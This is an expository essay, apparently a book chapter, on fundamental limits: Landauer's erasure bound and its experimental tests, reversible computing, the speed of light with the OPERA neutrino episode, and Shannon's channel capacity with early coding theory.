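Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, derive the minimum amount in a few lines. Before erasure the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the memory has two possible states and an entropy of *k* ln 2. Afterwards it has one possible state, and ln 1 is zero. The second law requires the surroundings to gain at least the *k* ln 2 that the memory lost, and at temperature *T* this takes heat of

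*Q* ≥ *kT* ln 2.

This is the Landauer limit. It applies to any memory with two equally likely states of equal size. If one state is larger than the other, erasing into the larger one can take less work, and *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reports an experiment in which it did. A colder memory also has a lower limit, but the total work stays the same, because an ideal refrigerator uses exactly the amount of work saved to move the heat from the memory back up to room temperature.

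In 1982 Bennett applied this result to the demon and argued that measurement can be done without dissipating energy. The demon's memory starts blank and changes to "left" or "right" to match the molecule, and since the two cases stay distinct, the process can run backwards. After the engine has lifted its weight, the memory still holds "left" or "right", and the demon must blank it before starting again. Blanking it takes at least *kT* ln 2 of work, exactly as much as the engine produced. A demon with plenty of blank memory could produce net work for a while, but only by using up that memory.

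### Measuring the cost of erasure

The heat is so small that no one tested the limit directly for half a century. Bérut and colleagues did so in 2012 with a glass bead two micrometres across, suspended in water. A laser switching between two points about a micrometre apart, ten thousand times a second, created two traps for the bead. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser to lower the barrier between the traps, moved the water to drag the bead towards the left trap, and then raised the barrier again. They calculated the heat from the drag force and the bead's recorded path.

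The average heat fell as they lengthened the drag from 5 to 40 seconds. Extrapolating to an infinitely slow erasure gave 0.72 *kT*, against a predicted 0.693 *kT*. The agreement is good, though each point had an error of about 0.15 *kT*. They also averaged only the runs in which the bead ended up in the correct trap, and relied on simulations to argue that the heat from moving the barrier was small. In some runs the bead released less heat than the limit, and in a few it absorbed heat. Boltzmann's version of the law allows this, because the limit applies only to the average.

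Later experiments were more precise. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, described the 2012 test as a test of partial erasure. They replaced the laser traps with electronics that track a particle and push it as if it were in a pair of wells.

A group in Lyon uses a similar method with a tiny springboard that vibrates about a thousand times a second. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) report in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* that an erasure lasting roughly 0.2 seconds comes within 1 percent of the Landauer limit. The work needed beyond the limit is inversely proportional to the duration, so the memory, like Carnot's engine, reaches its bound only when it runs infinitely slowly. By their fit, an erasure lasting ten vibrations, or about 9 milliseconds, needs 1.1 *kT* of work, some 60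 percent above the limit.

In very fast erasures, the springboard has no time to shed heat, so squeezing its motion into half the space doubles its temperature and raises the minimum work from 0.69 *kT* to at least *kT*. Barros and colleagues trained a neural network on a simulation of the springboard to find better ways of moving the wells. For an erasure lasting a single vibration, the learned method took a quarter as much work as the simple one and failed far less often.

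Dago and Bellon (2026), in *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, erased a bit with a springboard using only 78 percent of *kT* ln 2, but they conclude that the limit still holds once the memory in their electronics is counted. They had changed the electronics so that the wells switched slightly late each time the springboard crossed the middle. Each late switch drew a little energy out of the springboard and so cooled it. To switch late, the electronics must store which side the springboard came from, so they act as a Maxwell's demon. With a long enough delay, the measured work would fall to zero, and the unmeasured work of clearing the electronics' memory would be exactly *kT* ln 2.

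These memories are laboratory models. Computers mostly use DRAM, which stores each bit as charge on a capacitor. Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025), in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, built a silicon DRAM cell in which they could count single electrons, and erased it about two thousand times at room temperature. Erasure always released more heat than the Landauer limit, even when they did it so slowly that speed no longer affected the heat.

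This is because the cell has only one energy well. At a given voltage the capacitor has one preferred charge, and a stored 0 and a stored 1 both lie away from it. Erasure begins by letting the charge return to that value, which releases energy as heat. Doing this slowly doesn't prevent the loss, just as a balloon leaking through a pinhole still loses its stored energy.

Shimizu, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Charge discreteness and the energy efficiency of information erasure*, calculated how the energy needed to erase a bit depends on reliability. For a cell that holds many electrons, their formula gives about 18 *kT* at an error rate of one in a billion, or 26 times the Landauer limit. This bound comes from the cell's design, and a different cell could use less energy. If the capacitor were so small or so cold that only two charge states mattered, the energy would approach the Landauer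 limit. Their own device would have to run below about 25 K to reach that regime, and the signal for reading the bit would then shrink to around one electron.

Superconductors are another candidate for memory that operates near the Landauer limit. Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, used a vortex, a tiny whirl of current that carries magnetic field through a superconductor. They drove it back and forth between two resting places at 4.2 K, and the work per cycle was as low as four times the Landauer limit at that temperature. This is weaker evidence about erasure because their steady drive could not erase a bit. They only simulated erasure, and found that it would take energy within a factor of ten of the limit.

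### The dispute over the proof

In the late 1990s the philosophers of physics John Earman and John Norton argued that Landauer's principle cannot explain why the demon fails. If the demon is an ordinary physical system that obeys the second law, that law already explains the failure, and talk of information adds nothing. If the demon does not have to obey the second law, no principle derived from that law can stop it.

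Bennett concedes that they have a point. He defends the principle mainly as a teaching aid, because it corrects the belief that every measurement, copy or logical step must dissipate about *kT* of energy. The circularity is a problem for anyone who uses Landauer's principle to defend the second law. It matters much less when the principle is used as a limit on technology, because a limit that follows from the second law is as secure as Carnot's.

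Earman and Norton also described a demon that seems never to erase anything. It follows one set of instructions if the molecule is on the left and another if it is on the right. Each set ends by resetting a memory whose content is already known, which should be possible without dissipating heat. Bennett replies that both sets lead back to the same first instruction. Once the demon returns there, its state no longer shows which set it followed, so it has lost a bit, just as it would by erasing one.

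Norton also objects that the usual derivation of *kT* ln 2 assigns an entropy of *k* ln 2 to a bit merely because nobody knows its value. The particle is in one well or the other, and the barrier keeps it there, so he thinks the derivation treats ignorance as a physical property of the memory.

In his own argument, Norton counts arrangements of the memory and its surroundings together. The same procedure must bring either starting state to the same final condition and leave no trace of which one it was. Under the laws of mechanics, two separate sets of arrangements cannot fit into the space of one, so the final condition must have room for both. If the two states are of equal size, this at least doubles the number of arrangements and so raises entropy by at least *k* ln 2. This matches the standard figure, but the two accounts differ when one value of the bit is more likely than the other.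 For a bit that is 0 in 99 percent of cases, the standard formula gives a minimum of 0.056 *kT*, while Norton's minimum is still 0.69 *kT*.

Norton also argues that no real process can get near the limit. If erasure raised total entropy by only *k* ln 2, the system would be just twice as likely to be in the erased state as to have returned to its initial state. Raising the odds to 20 to 1 requires an entropy increase of about 3*k*, and reliable memories require more.

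Slow erasures on the springboard failed less than once in a thousand tries while using almost exactly the minimum work, but the experimenters counted only the work done on the springboard, not the energy used by the equipment around it. In the bead test, the laser emitted about 0.6 joules during a 40-second erasure, some 10²⁰ times the Landauer limit. The experiments therefore support the limit for the memory itself, but can't show how close a complete machine could come to it.

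Philosophers and physicists still debate the proof of Landauer's principle. Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, gives one that accounts for fluctuations, while *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) attributes the entropy increase to measurement, as most of Szilard's readers once did. They disagree about which step produces the entropy, but none of them expects the demon to violate the second law.

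### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies to computers only to the extent that they have to erase information, as much of ordinary logic does. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. Landauer called such operations logically irreversible. He saw that a machine could avoid them by keeping extra information at every step, but thought it would fill up with intermediate results. Preparing enough blank memory beforehand would use about as much energy as the erasures it avoided, so he concluded that such a machine would not be a useful computer.

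Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, found a way round this. The leftover results are not random, because the machine computed them and can therefore uncompute them. His method has three stages:

1. Run the program, recording at each step whatever is needed to undo it.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory. This is reversible, because subtracting the original from the copy restores the blank.
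3. Run the program backwards, clearing the record step by step, until the machine is back where it started.

The machine ends up with the input and the answer, and has erased nothing. Yves Lecerf had published a similar scheme in 1963, but he treated it as pure mathematics and it attracted little attention.

This method takes about twice as many steps as the original program. Memory is the larger problem, because the record grows with every step. In 1989 Bennett showed how to use less memory but more time by dividing the program into segments and saving a snapshot of the machine after each one. The machine clears old snapshots early by recomputing and undoing the segments that led to them. With 1,024 segments, the simplest version stores at most 11 snapshots at once, but it runs segments 59,049 times, about 58 times as often as the original program. Other versions use more snapshots and less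 time. In 2000 Klaus-Jörn Lange, Pierre McKenzie and Alain Tapp showed that a reversible machine can manage with essentially no extra memory, but its running time may be exponentially longer.

Reversible logic also has to run on suitable hardware. In designs Bennett calls Brownian, random thermal motion moves the parts and a weak force nudges them forwards. The heat released per step is proportional to that force, so it approaches zero only as the machine slows to a standstill. Ballistic designs, such as an imaginary computer made of colliding billiard balls, run at full speed without releasing heat, but they need perfect isolation from noise.

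There is some evidence that reversible steps can release little energy. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment in which moving charge through a resistor, without erasing any information, released much less energy than *kT* ln 2. Bennett's example from nature is the copying of DNA into RNA, which he says cells do through chemical reactions that are reversible in practice.

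Landauer (1994), in *Zig Zag Path to Understanding*, wrote of the search for computing's physical limits that "All of the first answers have been misleading." He had himself doubted reversible computers for twelve years before Bennett answered his doubts. Bennett's machines must still dissipate some energy, because real hardware has errors. A computer that corrects its errors accumulates a record of what went wrong. Because that record is random, the machine cannot uncompute it and must dissipate at least the Landauer limit to clear each bit.

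## The speed of light as a limit on signals

Carnot and Landauer set out to find limits, but nobody was looking for a top speed, and Newton's mechanics does not contain one. In Newton's theory, an object under a constant force gains speed at a steady rate, so a rocket that accelerated at the rate of a falling stone would pass the speed of light in just under a year. *Teaching special relativity in elementary physics or upper high school courses* (Blumetti, Buonaura and colleagues, 2025) treats this endless growth as a flaw in the theory and uses it to prepare students for a top speed. The growth proves little by itself, because unlimited speed is consistent with Newton's mechanics. The limit came from a conflict between mechanics and the theory of electricity and magnetism.

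### A conflict over light

In the 1860s Maxwell wrote a set of equations for the laws of electricity and magnetism. They contain a constant *c*, about 300,000 kilometres per second, which is the speed of light in empty space. Maxwell concluded that light is a wave in electric and magnetic fields. But in Newton's mechanics speeds add, so light from a lamp on a moving train should pass the platform at *c* plus the speed of the train. Maxwell's equations could then hold exactly for only one observer. Physicists supposed that this observer was at rest in the "ether", a medium that filled all space and carried light as air carries sound.

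The Earth moves round the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, so an ether wind should blow through every laboratory. The physicist Albert Michelson and the chemist Edward Morley tried to detect it in 1887. As Michelson and Morley, in *On the Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether*, describe, they split a beam of light in two, sent the halves along paths at right angles, and brought them back together to form a pattern of bright and dark fringes. A round trip along the wind should take slightly longer than one across it. Turning the apparatus through 90 degrees swaps the two paths, which should shift the fringes by

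2*D* × *v*²/*c*²,

where *D* is the length of each path in wavelengths and *v* is the speed of the Earth. Since *v*/*c* is about 1/10,000, the squared ratio is only one part in 100 million. Michelson had tried this in 1881 with an expected shift of 0.04 of a fringe, and vibration in the city made the fringes hard to see even at two in the morning. This time the two men bounced the light back and forth until *D* was 11 metres, or 20 million wavelengths, and floated everything on mercury on a massive stone, which they turned once every six minutes. They expected a shift of 0.4 of a fringe. The real shift was certainly less than a twentieth of that, and probably less than a fortieth.

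Michelson and Morley concluded that the Earth moves through the nearby ether at less than a quarter of its orbital speed, if at all, and that this ruled out a leading theory of how the ether behaves. They didn't conclude that everyone measures the same speed of light. They thought the solar system's own motion might have cancelled the Earth's that July, so they planned to repeat the test every three months. According to Gianfelice-Wendt (2021), in *Introduction to Special Relativity*, physicists repeated it with better equipment over the next fifty years and always got a negative result.

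Einstein (1905), in *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*, mentioned such failures only in passing. He began with a magnet and a coil of wire. The current in the coil depends only on how the two move relative to each other, yet physicists explained it in one way if the magnet moved and in another if the coil did. He proposed two postulates:

1. The laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion.
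2. Light travels through empty space at speed *c*, however its source is moving.

Together they mean that all these observers measure the same *c*, which is impossible if speeds simply add. Einstein removed the contradiction by dropping the assumption that all observers share a single time.

### From two postulates to a top speed

Suppose a ship moves past the Earth at speed *v*. An event happens at position *x* and time *t* as measured from the Earth, and at *x*′ and *t*′ as measured from the ship. Newton would have written *x*′ = *x* − *vt*. Allow for an unknown factor γ, which must be the same in both directions because neither observer is special:

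*x*′ = γ(*x* − *vt*) and *x* = γ(*x*′ + *vt*′).

A flash of light that leaves as the ship passes must obey both *x* = *ct* and *x*′ = *ct*′. Putting these into the two equations and multiplying them together gives *c*² = γ²(*c*² − *v*²), so

γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

and the two times are related by *t*′ = γ(*t* − *vx*/*c*²). Among other things, this means that a moving clock runs slow by the factor γ.

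If something moves forward at speed *w* relative to the ship, the same equations give its speed relative to the Earth as

*V* = (*v* + *w*)/(1 + *vw*/*c*²).

At everyday speeds the denominator is almost exactly 1, and speeds add as Newton thought. But if a ship moving at 0.9*c* launches a probe forward at 0.9*c* relative to the ship, the probe moves at 0.994*c*, not 1.8*c*. Einstein showed that two speeds below *c* always combine to a speed below *c*, and that adding any such speed to *c* gives *c* again. He wrote that in his theory the speed of light "plays the part, physically, of an infinitely great velocity". Gianfelice-Wendt points out that this speed limit was not one of the theory's postulates.

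Energy leads to the same conclusion. For momentum to balance in a collision whichever observer measures it, an object of mass *m* must have momentum γ*mv* instead of *mv*. The American chemists Gilbert Lewis and Richard Tolman showed this in 1909 by imagining two observers who pass each other and toss identical balls sideways so that they collide. Each observer sees the other's ball crossing the gap more slowly by the factor γ, and the extra γ in the momentum makes up for it. Force is the rate at which momentum changes, and adding up the work the force does gives the energy

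*E* = γ*mc*².

At rest γ is 1, so the total energy is *mc*². Motion adds (γ − 1)*mc*², which is 1.3 *mc*² at 0.9*c*, 6.1 *mc*² at 0.99*c* and 21 *mc*² at 0.999*c*. At high speeds each further 9 roughly triples the total energy, which grows without limit as the speed approaches *c*. A finite amount of energy can therefore bring an object arbitrarily close to *c* but never to *c*.

### Messages into the past

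The energy argument covers only things that start out slower than light. A second argument, about cause and effect, also applies to signals that would always be faster than light.

Suppose one event causes another by means of a signal with speed *w*, and the second happens a time Δ*t* after the first. For an observer moving at speed *v* in the same direction, the gap is

Δ*t*′ = γΔ*t*(1 − *vw*/*c*²).

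If *w* is no greater than *c*, the bracket is always positive and all observers agree that the cause came first. If *w* is greater than *c*, an observer moving faster than *c*²/*w* finds that the effect came before its cause.

This is strange, but it leads to a contradiction only if the receiver can reply. Suppose a ship passes the Earth at 0.8*c*, and both clocks are set to midnight at that moment. The Earth and the ship each have a device that sends messages at 4*c* relative to the sender. At this speed γ is 5/3, so each side finds that the other's clock runs at three fifths the rate of its own.

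1. The Earth sends a message at 16:00, when the ship is 12.8 light-hours away. The message gains on the ship at 3.2*c* and catches it four hours later, at 20:00 Earth time. The ship's slow clock reads 12:00.
2. The ship replies at once. From its point of view, the Earth has been receding at 0.8*c* for 12 hours and is 9.6 light-hours away. The reply takes three hours and arrives at 15:00 ship time. The Earth's clock, which is the slow one from here, reads 9:00.

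The people on Earth receive the answer seven hours before they send the question, and could then decide not to send it. The same thing can happen with any signal faster than light if the ship is fast enough, and the speed required is always below *c*.

The argument has two premises. The first is Einstein's first postulate, which guarantees that the device works the same way on the ship as on Earth. The second is that nobody can send a message into their own past. It plays the role that the ban on perpetual motion played for Carnot and, like that ban, has not been proved. Faster-than-light signals could be consistent with the second premise if the first were false. For example, if every such signal travelled at 4*c* relative to one special frame of reference, no reply could arrive before its question. But that would bring back something very like the ether, and no experiment has found such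 a frame.

### Electrons that stop getting faster

From 1901 the German physicist Walter Kaufmann measured how magnetic and electric fields bend the paths of fast electrons. His results contradicted Einstein's theory. Later versions of the experiment agreed with it, but no measurement of this kind was precise enough to rule out the rival theories of the electron until 1940.

William Bertozzi's experiment at MIT, published in 1964, was much more direct. He accelerated electrons to energies between 0.5 and 15 MeV and timed them over 8.4 metres. (One MeV is the energy an electron gains from a million volts.) Genesee Community College's *The Ultimate Speed*, a worksheet for students who watch a film of the experiment, sets out the two predictions. An electron's *mc*² is 0.511 MeV, so Newton's formula gives a speed of

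*v* = *c*√(2 × 15/0.511) ≈ 7.7*c*

at 15 MeV, and Einstein's gives 0.9995*c*. Newton's electrons should have covered the distance in under 4 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and Einstein's in 28. Even at 0.5 MeV the formulas are far apart, at 1.4*c* and 0.86*c*. The measured speeds followed Einstein's curve and levelled off at *c*. With errors of around 10 percent, Bertozzi could not have told 0.9995*c* from *c* itself, but he could easily rule out 7.7*c*.

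Bertozzi checked whether the electric field acts too weakly on fast electrons to give them the extra energy. In two of the runs, he measured how much the electrons heated the aluminium disc they hit. The heating showed that they had received the energy, but hardly any of it had gone into increasing their speed.

Unstable particles also decay more slowly when they travel in fast beams. Half of any group of pions at rest decay within 18 nanoseconds. At 0.99*c*, half would remain after about 5 metres if their clocks ran at the normal rate, but Gianfelice-Wendt reports that half survive for 37 metres, as expected if their clocks run seven times slow. Accelerator engineers rely on these relativistic effects. In a large ring, adding energy to particles already near *c* barely changes how often they go round, but keeping them on course takes ever stronger magnets.

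### The neutrinos that arrived early

In September 2011 a large collaboration reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Neutrinos are particles with very little mass that pass easily through rock. These had travelled about 730 kilometres from CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, to the OPERA detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reported that they arrived 60.7 nanoseconds sooner than light would have, a speed about 25 parts in a million greater than light's.

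The team had measured carefully. Surveyors had determined the distance between the two sites to within 20 centimetres, which light covers in less than a nanosecond. Swiss specialists had calibrated the satellite link between the sites' clocks, and a German institute had checked it with a portable device. The result was based on 16,111 neutrinos recorded over three years. The team estimated its random and systematic errors at about 7 nanoseconds each, so the anomaly was six times the combined error. If those estimates were right, the anomaly was very unlikely to be due to chance.

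Strong evidence against the OPERA result already existed, and Adam and colleagues cited some of it themselves. In 1987 detectors on Earth caught neutrinos from a star that had exploded about 168,000 light-years away, and their speed matched that of light to within two parts in a billion. If they had exceeded the speed of light by as much as OPERA's neutrinos appeared to, they would have arrived four years before the light, but they arrived only a few hours before it. This didn't settle the matter, because OPERA's neutrinos had more than a thousand times as much energy and might have behaved differently.

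The OPERA collaboration published the anomaly without offering a theory to explain it, and kept looking for a mistake. That autumn CERN sent much shorter pulses so that OPERA could time neutrinos individually, and they still arrived about 60 nanoseconds early. This ruled out the shape of the earlier pulses as the cause. The fault was in the timing equipment in Italy, which was the same in both tests.

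In early 2012 the team found that a fibre-optic cable carrying the satellite time signal to the detector's main clock was not properly plugged in. Less light got through, so the receiving circuit took longer to respond and the clock ran late, which made every arrival look early. A second fault, in the clock's oscillator, had partly hidden the size of the error. In March, Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012) reported in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS beam* that neutrinos from the same beam, timed with a separate detector, showed no sign of outrunning light. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2012) found the same when they repeated the OPERA measurement with data taken specially that year.

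Most physicists had expected an error, and I think they were right to, given how many other measurements would have had to be wrong for the claim to be true. They still took the claim seriously enough to test it. The quoted errors covered only the faults the team had thought of, which did not include a loose plug.

### What can outrun light

The limit is the speed of light in empty space, *c*. Light in water travels at three quarters of *c*, and fast electrons in the cooling pool of a nuclear reactor overtake it, which produces a blue glow.

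A spot of light can move at any speed. If a laser on Earth turns through half a degree in a hundredth of a second, its spot crosses the face of the Moon at about 350,000 kilometres per second, faster than *c*. But nothing travels from one side of the Moon to the other. Each part of the beam travels out from the Earth at *c*, and an astronaut at one edge of the Moon cannot use the spot to send a message to an astronaut at the other.

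Galaxies more than about 14 billion light-years away also recede from us faster than *c*, because the space between us and them is expanding. The limit applies to objects moving past one another, so it does not restrict how fast that distance grows, and no galaxy overtakes a ray of light in its own neighbourhood.

In quantum mechanics, physicists can prepare two particles so that, if people far apart make the same measurement on each, the results are always opposite. When they make different measurements, the results are correlated in ways that no instructions carried by the particles from the start could produce, unless some influence travelled faster than light. But each person sees only random results, with the same odds whatever the other person does, so neither can use the particles to send a signal. They can detect the correlation only by comparing results, and that requires ordinary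 communication, which is no faster than light.

### Signals at the limit, spacecraft far below it

Communications engineers have already reached this bound with radio waves, which cross space at *c*. Light in a glass fibre travels at about two thirds of *c*, so a message from New York to London takes at least 28 milliseconds by fibre, and no technology could get it there in less than 19. A message to Mars takes between 3 and 22 minutes, depending on where the planets are. The delay also matters inside computers, because light travels only 30 centimetres in a nanosecond.

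Spacecraft are nowhere near it. The fastest so far, NASA's Parker Solar Probe, reached 192 kilometres per second in December 2024, or about 1/1,560 of *c*, and it got most of that speed by falling towards the Sun. What a rocket can do for itself depends on its propellant. If the exhaust leaves at speed *u*, and burning the propellant reduces the rocket's mass from *m*₀ to *m*₁, the gain in speed is

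Δ*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁).

Burning hydrogen with oxygen releases about 13 million joules per kilogram. If all of that energy went into moving the exhaust, its speed *u* would be about 5.2 kilometres per second, and the best real engines reach about 4.5. At that exhaust speed, a rocket that is 95 percent propellant at launch gains about 13.5 kilometres per second, or about 1/22,000 of *c*. Extra propellant helps little, because the speed gained grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of starting mass to final mass. To reach 1 percent of *c*, the rocket would need a starting mass about 10²⁹⁰ times its final mass, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

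The energy in the propellant therefore limits vehicle speeds before *c* does, and a 1961 extrapolation of those speeds failed at around this lower limit. The limit depends on the vehicle's design, and other designs can exceed it. A sail pushed by a laser on Earth, for example, would carry no propellant.

Accelerating one kilogram to a tenth of the speed of light takes 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, the output of a large power station for five days, even if no energy is wasted. A one-tonne spacecraft would need the station's output for 14 years. Relativity accounts for less than 1 percent of this energy, and the rest is Newton's ½*mv*².

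## Shannon's channel capacity

Radio signals already travel at the speed of light, so nobody can make them arrive sooner, but engineers can try to send more information per second. Noise, the random disturbance that every wire, amplifier and receiver adds, makes this harder. According to Scientific American, engineers before 1948 dealt with noise mainly by transmitting with more power or repeating the message.

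Repeating each bit of a message reduces errors but slows transmission. Suppose a line randomly flips one bit in a hundred. If the sender transmits each bit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, only about 3 bits in 10,000 are wrong, but the message takes three times as long. Sending each bit five times reduces the errors to about 1 in 100,000, but the message takes five times as long. It was natural to conclude that the speed must fall to zero as the error rate does.

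Shannon (1948) proved this wrong in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. On this line, a sender can transmit at 91.9 percent of full speed and make errors as rare as they want. Reducing errors to one in a trillion rather than one in a thousand requires a more elaborate code, but not a slower speed. Above 91.9 percent, no code can make errors arbitrarily rare.

Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley, engineers in the Bell telephone system, had worked on a similar question in the 1920s. They found that the information a line can carry grows with its bandwidth (the range of frequencies it lets through) and with the logarithm of the number of signal levels in use. But they left noise out of their formulas, so they couldn't work out how many levels a receiver could tell apart. Lundheim, in *On Shannon and "Shannon's formula"*, suggests that they saw noise as one of many practical imperfections to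 ignore when looking for a fundamental limit.

That became harder to believe in the 1930s with the invention of FM radio and pulse code modulation, which sends speech as a stream of numbers. Both used extra bandwidth to overcome noise. By 1949 at least four other researchers had published formulas much like Shannon's for noisy channels. Lundheim thinks the field was ready for the formula. He considers Shannon's most astonishing result to be that error-free communication is possible over any noisy channel below a certain rate, rather than the formula itself.

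### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Shannon measured information by the uncertainty it removes. One bit is the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. If a source produces symbols at random with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, its Shannon entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

bits per symbol. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time has only 0.081 bits, because anyone can guess the result and nearly always be right. Shannon took the name from thermodynamic entropy, which has a formula of the same form.

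Entropy also limits how far you can compress a message. A long run of *n* symbols almost always belongs to a set of about 2^(*nH*) typical sequences, so about *nH* bits are enough to identify it. You could record a million tosses of the biased coin in about 81,000 bits.

Now let *X* be the symbol sent and *Y* the symbol received. The conditional entropy *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty about *X* that remains once the receiver has seen *Y*. Mutual information is the amount of uncertainty that the transmission removed:

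*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*).

If the sender puts 1,000 random bits a second into the line with 1 percent errors, about 990 arrive correctly. But the receiver doesn't know which ones are wrong, and identifying them would take another 81 bits a second, so the line conveys 919 bits a second. If it flipped half of all bits at random, about 500 a second would still arrive correctly, but the line would convey no information, because the receiver could do just as well by tossing a coin.

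The sender can choose how often to use each symbol, and some choices suit the noise better than others. Channel capacity is the mutual information for the best choice:

*C* = max *I*(*X*;*Y*).

A line that flips each bit with probability *p* carries the most information when 0 and 1 are sent equally often. Its capacity is 1 − *H*(*p*) bits per bit sent, where *H*(*p*) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. With an error rate of 1 percent, the capacity is 0.919.

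### Both halves of the proof

To get close to capacity, the sender has to encode the message in long blocks. A code assigns each possible block a codeword, a string of *n* bits to transmit. On the same line, noise flips about 0.01*n* of those bits, in one of about 2^(0.081*n*) likely patterns.

It is easier to see why rates above capacity fail. Each codeword can arrive as any of about 2^(0.081*n*) different strings. The receiver can tell two codewords apart reliably only if their sets of likely strings hardly overlap. There are only 2^*n* strings of *n* bits, so there is room for at most about

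2^*n* / 2^(0.081*n*) = 2^(0.919*n*)

codewords. If the sender uses more than that, some sets must overlap and the receiver has to guess. Sudan (2004), in *Essential Coding Theory*, emphasises that this holds whatever methods the sender and receiver use. Mathematicians call this half of the theorem the converse.

The counting argument leaves open whether anyone can pack the sets so tightly. Shannon showed that they can, by choosing the codewords at random. Suppose the sender wants a rate of *R* message bits per transmitted bit, and so picks 2^(*Rn*) codewords by tossing coins. When a string arrives, the receiver considers every string that the noise could plausibly have turned into it. There are about 2^(0.081*n*) of these, and the true codeword is almost certainly among them. The chance that a particular wrong codeword is also among them is 2^(0.081*n*)/2^*n*, or 2^(−0.919*n*). With 2^(*Rn*)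 codewords in all, the chance that any wrong one is there is at most about

2^(−(0.919 − *R*)*n*).

If *R* is below 0.919, this shrinks toward zero as the blocks get longer. At a rate of 0.9, every extra thousand bits of block length divides it by about half a million. Noise will sometimes flip more bits than the receiver allows for, but this also becomes rarer in longer blocks, because the share of flipped bits tends to be closer to 1 percent.

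That figure is an average over all the codes the coin tosses might have produced. They can't all be worse than average, so at least one must be good, and nearly all are.

Yet the argument doesn't produce a usable code. With blocks of 1,000 bits and a rate of 0.9, there are 2⁹⁰⁰ codewords, or about 10²⁷¹, far too many for the sender to store or the receiver to search. A code with a simple pattern wouldn't need a stored list, but a code chosen at random almost certainly has no such pattern. Robert Gallager, who worked with Shannon at MIT, explains in Golomb, Berlekamp and colleagues, *Claude Elwood Shannon (1916–2001)*, that almost any code would work very well and that the difficulty was finding decoders someone could build.

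### The telephone line

Real channels usually carry continuous signals such as voltages. If a channel has bandwidth *B* in hertz, average signal power *S* and noise power *N*, its capacity is

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

bits per second. This assumes that the noise is independent of the signal, equally strong at every frequency in the band, and distributed along a bell curve.

Shannon (1949), in *Communication in the Presence of Noise*, represented each signal as a point in a space with many dimensions. A signal with a bandwidth of *B* hertz that lasts *T* seconds is fully described by 2*BT* measurements of its strength, which are the point's coordinates. An hour of television with a bandwidth of 5 million hertz is a point in 36 billion dimensions.

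Noise moves the point within a small ball whose radius is proportional to √*N*. All the received signals lie within a larger ball whose radius is proportional to √(*S* + *N*). Volume in this space grows as the radius to the power 2*BT*, so the large ball has room for about (1 + *S*/*N*)^(*BT*) of the small ones. Each small ball can stand for a different message. Taking the logarithm of the number of messages and dividing by *T* gives the formula.

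An ordinary telephone line passes a band of about 3,000 hertz, and the signal may be 1,000 times as strong as the noise. Its capacity is then

3,000 × log₂(1,001) ≈ 30,000 bits per second.

Doubling the power adds only about 3,000 bits per second, because power is inside the logarithm. Doubling the bandwidth helps much more, raising capacity to about 54,000 bits per second even though the wider band lets in twice as much noise.

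Widening the band while the signal power and the noise per hertz stay the same raises capacity only toward a limit of about 4.3 million bits per second. The limit exists because each bit must reach the receiver with an energy of at least *N*₀ ln 2, where *N*₀ is the noise power per hertz. For thermal noise, *N*₀ equals *kT*, where *T* is now the temperature, so the minimum is *kT* ln 2, the same as the Landauer limit. Here, though, the energy is that of the arriving signal, which the receiver need not turn into heat.

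Telephone modems took decades to approach their limit. According to MIT News, they stayed at 9,600 bits per second for years, until engineers in the early 1980s showed that new codes could raise the rate by 25 percent. A 1994 standard reached 28,800 bits per second, and a later version reached 33,600 on lines somewhat better than the one in the example.

### Fifty years of codes

Coding theorists measure how far a system is from capacity by comparing the signal power it uses with the least that could carry data reliably at the same rate. They express this gap in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which 10 dB is a factor of ten and 3 dB is roughly a factor of two. Costello and Forney (2006), in *Channel Coding*, give a gap of 7.8 dB, or six times the minimum power, for a system that uses no code and gets one bit in 100,000 wrong.

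Richard Hamming, a colleague of Shannon's at Bell Labs, devised one of the earliest error-correcting codes. It adds three check bits to every four message bits. Each check bit makes the number of 1s even in a particular group of four positions. If noise flips one of the seven bits, the combination of checks that fail identifies which. If a channel flips at most one bit in every block of seven, and the eight possibilities (no flip, or a flip in any one of the seven positions) are equally likely, its capacity is 4/7, and Hamming's code reaches it exactly. Ordinary noise sometimes flips two bits in the same block, which this code can't correct.

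In the 1950s and 1960s most coding theorists used algebra to design codes whose codewords differ in as many positions as possible. Some of these codes became very useful, and compact discs rely on one family of them, but they were a poor way to approach capacity. Marcel Golay's 1949 code corrects any three errors in a block of 23 bits, but Costello and Forney's figures imply that it leaves a gap to capacity of about 7.2 dB, hardly better than using no code. Part of the problem was that receivers first rounded each incoming signal to a 0 or a 1. This discarded the difference between a clear 1 and a doubtful one, and lost 2 to 3 dB.

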